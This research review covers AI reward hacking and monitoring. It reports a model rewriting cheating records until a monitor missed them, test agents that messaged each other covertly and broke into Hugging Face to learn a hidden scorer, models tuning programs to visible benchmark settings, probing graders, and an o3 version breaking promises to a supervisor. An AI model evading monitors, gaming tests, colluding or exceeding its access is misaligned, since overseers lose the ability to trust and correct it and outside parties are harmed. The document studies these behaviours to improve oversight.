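Like choosing when to stop training, this selection applies far less pressure than a reward would, but the pressure builds if the developer keeps changing the training and rerunning the same monitor. Developers can reduce the risk by comparing models on tasks where they can verify cheating without the monitor. They can then measure how much of the cheating the monitor catches, as well as how often it raises an alarm.

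An Anthropic experiment shows that repeated feedback from a monitor can help a model evade it. Anthropic took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After a single attempt, the monitor still detected every type of cheating often enough for it to count as a severe problem. After up to 50 edits guided by the monitor's explanations, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train models against this monitor. The monitor's reliability therefore depends partly on continuing to withhold it from training.

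Anthropic keeps its training monitors, audits and monitoring of models in use as an outer layer of checks, much as a researcher holds back test data, and doesn't adjust a remedy to satisfy them. When these checks reveal a problem, Anthropic builds a separate, simple test that reproduces the problem and uses that test to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source that resembles neither. After early versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures inside the company, such as giving themselves more access than they should have had, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, without checking the tasks against its evaluations along the way.

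Anthropic acknowledges that this still leaves some pressure, because developers choose which problems to fix based on what the outer layer finds. Repeated attempts to fix a problem add to that pressure. Outsiders can't judge how much this matters unless developers report how often they changed a model in response to a monitor.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators of how well monitoring works, including how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses and how much it helps to read the model's reasoning. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five, but not all. Publishing the indicators would expose a decline like Astra's sooner, but it would also give developers a reason to choose whichever training run had the best published figures. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests open, partly to make such gaming harder, and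 recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning. Those outsiders could then check a model with tests that the developer had not used to choose it.

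## AI agents that search for hidden scoring rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff can work out a secret bonus rule by comparing who got a bonus, but AI agents can search for hidden rules faster and in much greater numbers.

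### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and return a secret code as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

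The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. They didn't need Hugging Face to get the right codes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that they had found a way to cheat on any task within four hours. But a published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that a model would read the record of their actions and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for the others. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check.

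The evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, but some joined to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they relied on AI models for much of the analysis. They couldn't question the main model involved, and their agreement with OpenAI ruled out investigating how training had led to this behaviour.

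### Programs tuned to the test

A hidden test can also fail when nobody encourages cheating and the model has no way to reach the scorer. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up programs for graphics chips. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography. Each search went as follows:

1. The model read the task's specification and the best program so far, then wrote a new version.
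2. The test software checked the new version's answers and measured its speed on a few visible configurations, such as particular problem sizes.
3. If the score improved, the new version replaced the old one.
4. The model received the detailed results and tried again, for 10 to 15 rounds.
5. After the last round, the software tested the final program on a held-out configuration. The model never saw this result.

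In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. In 16 of these searches (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the held-out configuration.

| Task | Model | Speed on visible configurations (original = 1) | Speed on held-out configuration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast method only for the measured setting |
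| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast method only for the measured size |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Shared routine that slowed down under heavier use |
| Lookup proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answers | Incorrect constant in code that the search never ran |

A program receives settings such as the problem size when it runs, so it can check whether they match the measured ones and use a fast method only if they do. Nine of the 16 failures came from tuning a program to the measured settings and neglecting the rest. Two programs gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration, and three used methods that suited only the visible data or sizes. In the remaining two, the chip was already working near its limit, so even a good program could not run faster.

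No prompt told the models to cheat. Keeping whichever version scored higher on the visible configurations was enough.

Three of the 12 cryptography specifications mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. For each of the three, at least one model wrote a fast method specifically for that configuration. Four final programs passed the held-out test this way, and Gallego counted them as successes, so the 30% figure understates the gaming. Counting those four as gaming, but not the two that had reached the chip's limit, gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

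Gallego then repeated the three tasks with and without disclosing the held-out configuration in the specification. Without the disclosure, the special methods that depended on it disappeared. One program's speed on that configuration fell from 2.31 times the original's to 0.68 times, so the leak had hidden a real failure. But the overall share of programs that passed did not change. Hiding a configuration also doesn't help if a model can guess it. Cryptographic standards use only a few common sizes, and one model prepared for a standard size without any prompting.

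Written rules did little to prevent gaming. The specifications required programs to work with any settings, and the sumcheck specification prohibited building particular values into the code. The winning program complied with this rule by reading the value when it ran, but it used its special method if the value matched the one in the benchmark.

The hidden tests that stayed valid changed something the models could neither look up nor predict. One replaced evenly spread data with heavily skewed data, which cut a speed-up from 8.36 times to 1.18 times. Another used the same code in a way that put more load on the chip. Others checked calculations that the search had never run, or used sizes such as 192 and 1,536 instead of the powers of two that the models predicted. The hidden tests also had to measure speed, because eight of the nine programs tuned to the measured settings gave correct answers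 on the hidden configuration but ran slower than the original.

These results come from one type of chip and one search for each model and task. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the sumcheck program again ran at about 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, but it used a different trick. One of the other two speed-ups didn't recur. The exact failure rate is therefore uncertain.

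### Why an available grader undoes a hidden test

The models in these searches received only 10 to 15 rounds of results. An agent that can call the grader without limit can learn much more.

Suppose a grader accepts an answer only if a number in it is above a secret cutoff, which could be any of 128 values. An agent can find the cutoff in seven calls to the grader by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. With 128 calls, it could find 18 such cutoffs.

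*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the Hugging Face attack, though a different OpenAI model was responsible for most of it.

A larger test gives some protection. Gallego proves a limit on how far repeated feedback can inflate a score, which applies the reasoning about adaptive overfitting to program search. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the grader gives k yes-or-no answers about N randomly chosen test cases, the inflation is, with 95% confidence, at most

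100 × √([(k + 1)·ln 2 + ln 20] / 2N)

points. Keeping it within 10 points after 128 answers takes about 4,600 test cases. If the agent had to write all 128 versions before getting any answers, about 390 would be enough. With only three configurations, the limit exceeds the whole 100-point scale after just ten answers, so a high score on them guarantees nothing about other configurations.

A record of how an agent worked may show whether it tuned its work to the grader. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 research tasks based on published papers, whose findings they withheld. The agents had a numerical target to pursue in 30 tasks, but in the other 70 they had no measure of progress to tune to.

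Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and agent software on every task. A separate agent inspected each run's code, logs, data and report. On 50 runs that experts had also examined, this agent found 81% of the failures the experts had recorded, while a model that read only the transcript found 64%. Evaluators who must give agents access to a grader could inspect runs this way to look for tuning, although they would still miss some cases.

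### Do models follow what they think the grader wants?

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model hacks its reward when it earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. A boat-racing agent that spins in circles to score points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a reward. A coding model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

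This makes reward-seeking hard to detect when the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed their grader wanted:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite.
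2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies tasks that didn't mention the preferences.
4. They compared how often each copy used each style.

If the two copies differ in the grader's favour, the model is following what it believes the grader wants. The documents had to give users the opposite preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers put the preferences in documents because a model might disbelieve them in a prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

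They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. But on two of the four main tests, the increase in siding with the grader was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed.

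In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing the task or honesty, while OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
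|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at a similar rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but this good behaviour depended on its belief about the grader, which could change. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

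Training a model to cheat also strengthened the effect. On one coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

A monitor that counted mentions of graders would have missed most of the change between the early and late versions of o3. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, reasoning about graders appeared in 30% to 32% of transcripts for both versions.

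Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions had learned the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. But they tested versions without safety training, so the figures don't show how the released o3 behaves. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce reward-seeking only under some conditions, which could include the length of training or the variety of tasks.

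### How training could spread reward-seeking

Training can make a habit more common even if the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a habit that is visible in the model's answers,

change in the habit = covariance(w, s)

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the habit and w is how many times as likely that answer becomes after a training step. Covariance is positive when the answers that show the habit are also the ones that become more likely.

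Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts. These attempts tend to earn more reward, so a training step makes them 1.2 times as likely, raising their share to 24%. Training can't reinforce a habit that never appears in the model's attempts.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a random guess. Models could learn to guess what a grader wants in the same way if doing so often earns more reward than only working on the task.

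Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in all of them if they all take place there, but in only 100 if they are spread evenly over 100 environments. Working out what the grader rewards may still help in every attempt. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough.

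Developers could test this by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing but different numbers of environments, then using the fictional documents to measure how far each copy sides with its grader.

### Secrecy or training?

Secrecy about the scoring may have prompted the search that led to the Hugging Face attack. The agents already knew how to produce the codes, but they didn't know whether the scorer would accept them. If OpenAI had told them that nothing would check how they got the codes, they would have had much less reason to investigate the scorer. They would probably have submitted the codes instead, which might have prevented the attack but made the scores useless. If OpenAI had checked how the agents got the codes and fully described the check to them, agents with impossible tasks would still have had a motive to defeat it.

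The search may instead have come from earlier training that rewarded guessing how the grader scores or manipulating it. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour breaking safety rules whenever violations bring more reward on average than compliance, even after penalties for the violations a monitor detects.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 1 point for a detected violation. Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and rule-breaking attempts succeed 90% of the time. If the monitor detects 30% of violations, breaking the rules earns an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for honesty. The monitor would have to detect more than 70% of violations for honesty to earn more. If the task can't be completed honestly, an honest attempt earns nothing, so the monitor would have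 to detect more than 90%.

This shows how training could produce such behaviour. It doesn't show that OpenAI's training did, but there are some signs that it might have. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. The agents in the July incident also tried to disguise their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned in training that graders don't look at reasoning, since OpenAI tries to keep reasoning out of the reward. But they could also have got that idea from the paper about ExploitGym.

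In Gallego's experiment with the leaked configurations, the gaming that depended on the held-out configuration disappeared when the specifications stopped revealing it. This suggests that secrecy does not always provoke a search, but those models could only submit programs and had no way to look for the missing information. Secrecy may still prompt a search by agents that can explore the computers around them.

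An experiment could separate the explanations by varying secrecy and training independently. In a sealed environment, researchers would give an early and a late version of one model the same tasks. Half the runs would include the full scoring rule and half would not. The researchers would then count the runs in which the agent tried to investigate or tamper with the scorer. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

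| Cause of the search | Early version, rule published | Early version, rule hidden | Late version, rule published | Late version, rule hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy alone | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Training alone | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Secrecy and training together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% |

The tasks would have to include both possible and impossible ones, because agents that can't succeed honestly have more reason to look for another way. A version from late in training may also search more just because it is more capable. To control for this, researchers could train another copy for equally long on tasks where guessing the grader's preferences never increased the reward.

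Developers could also check their training records to see whether attempts that investigated the grader earned more reward than other attempts at the same task. If they did, training would have reinforced the habit. Otherwise, training would be a much weaker explanation for it. Outside researchers would need access to those records to check this.

Agents might also recognise the experiment as a test. When Højmark and colleagues made the grader's preference conflict with the user's, GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. If agents rarely investigated the scorer in an experiment like this, they may have had no tendency to do so, or they may have realised they were being tested for it.
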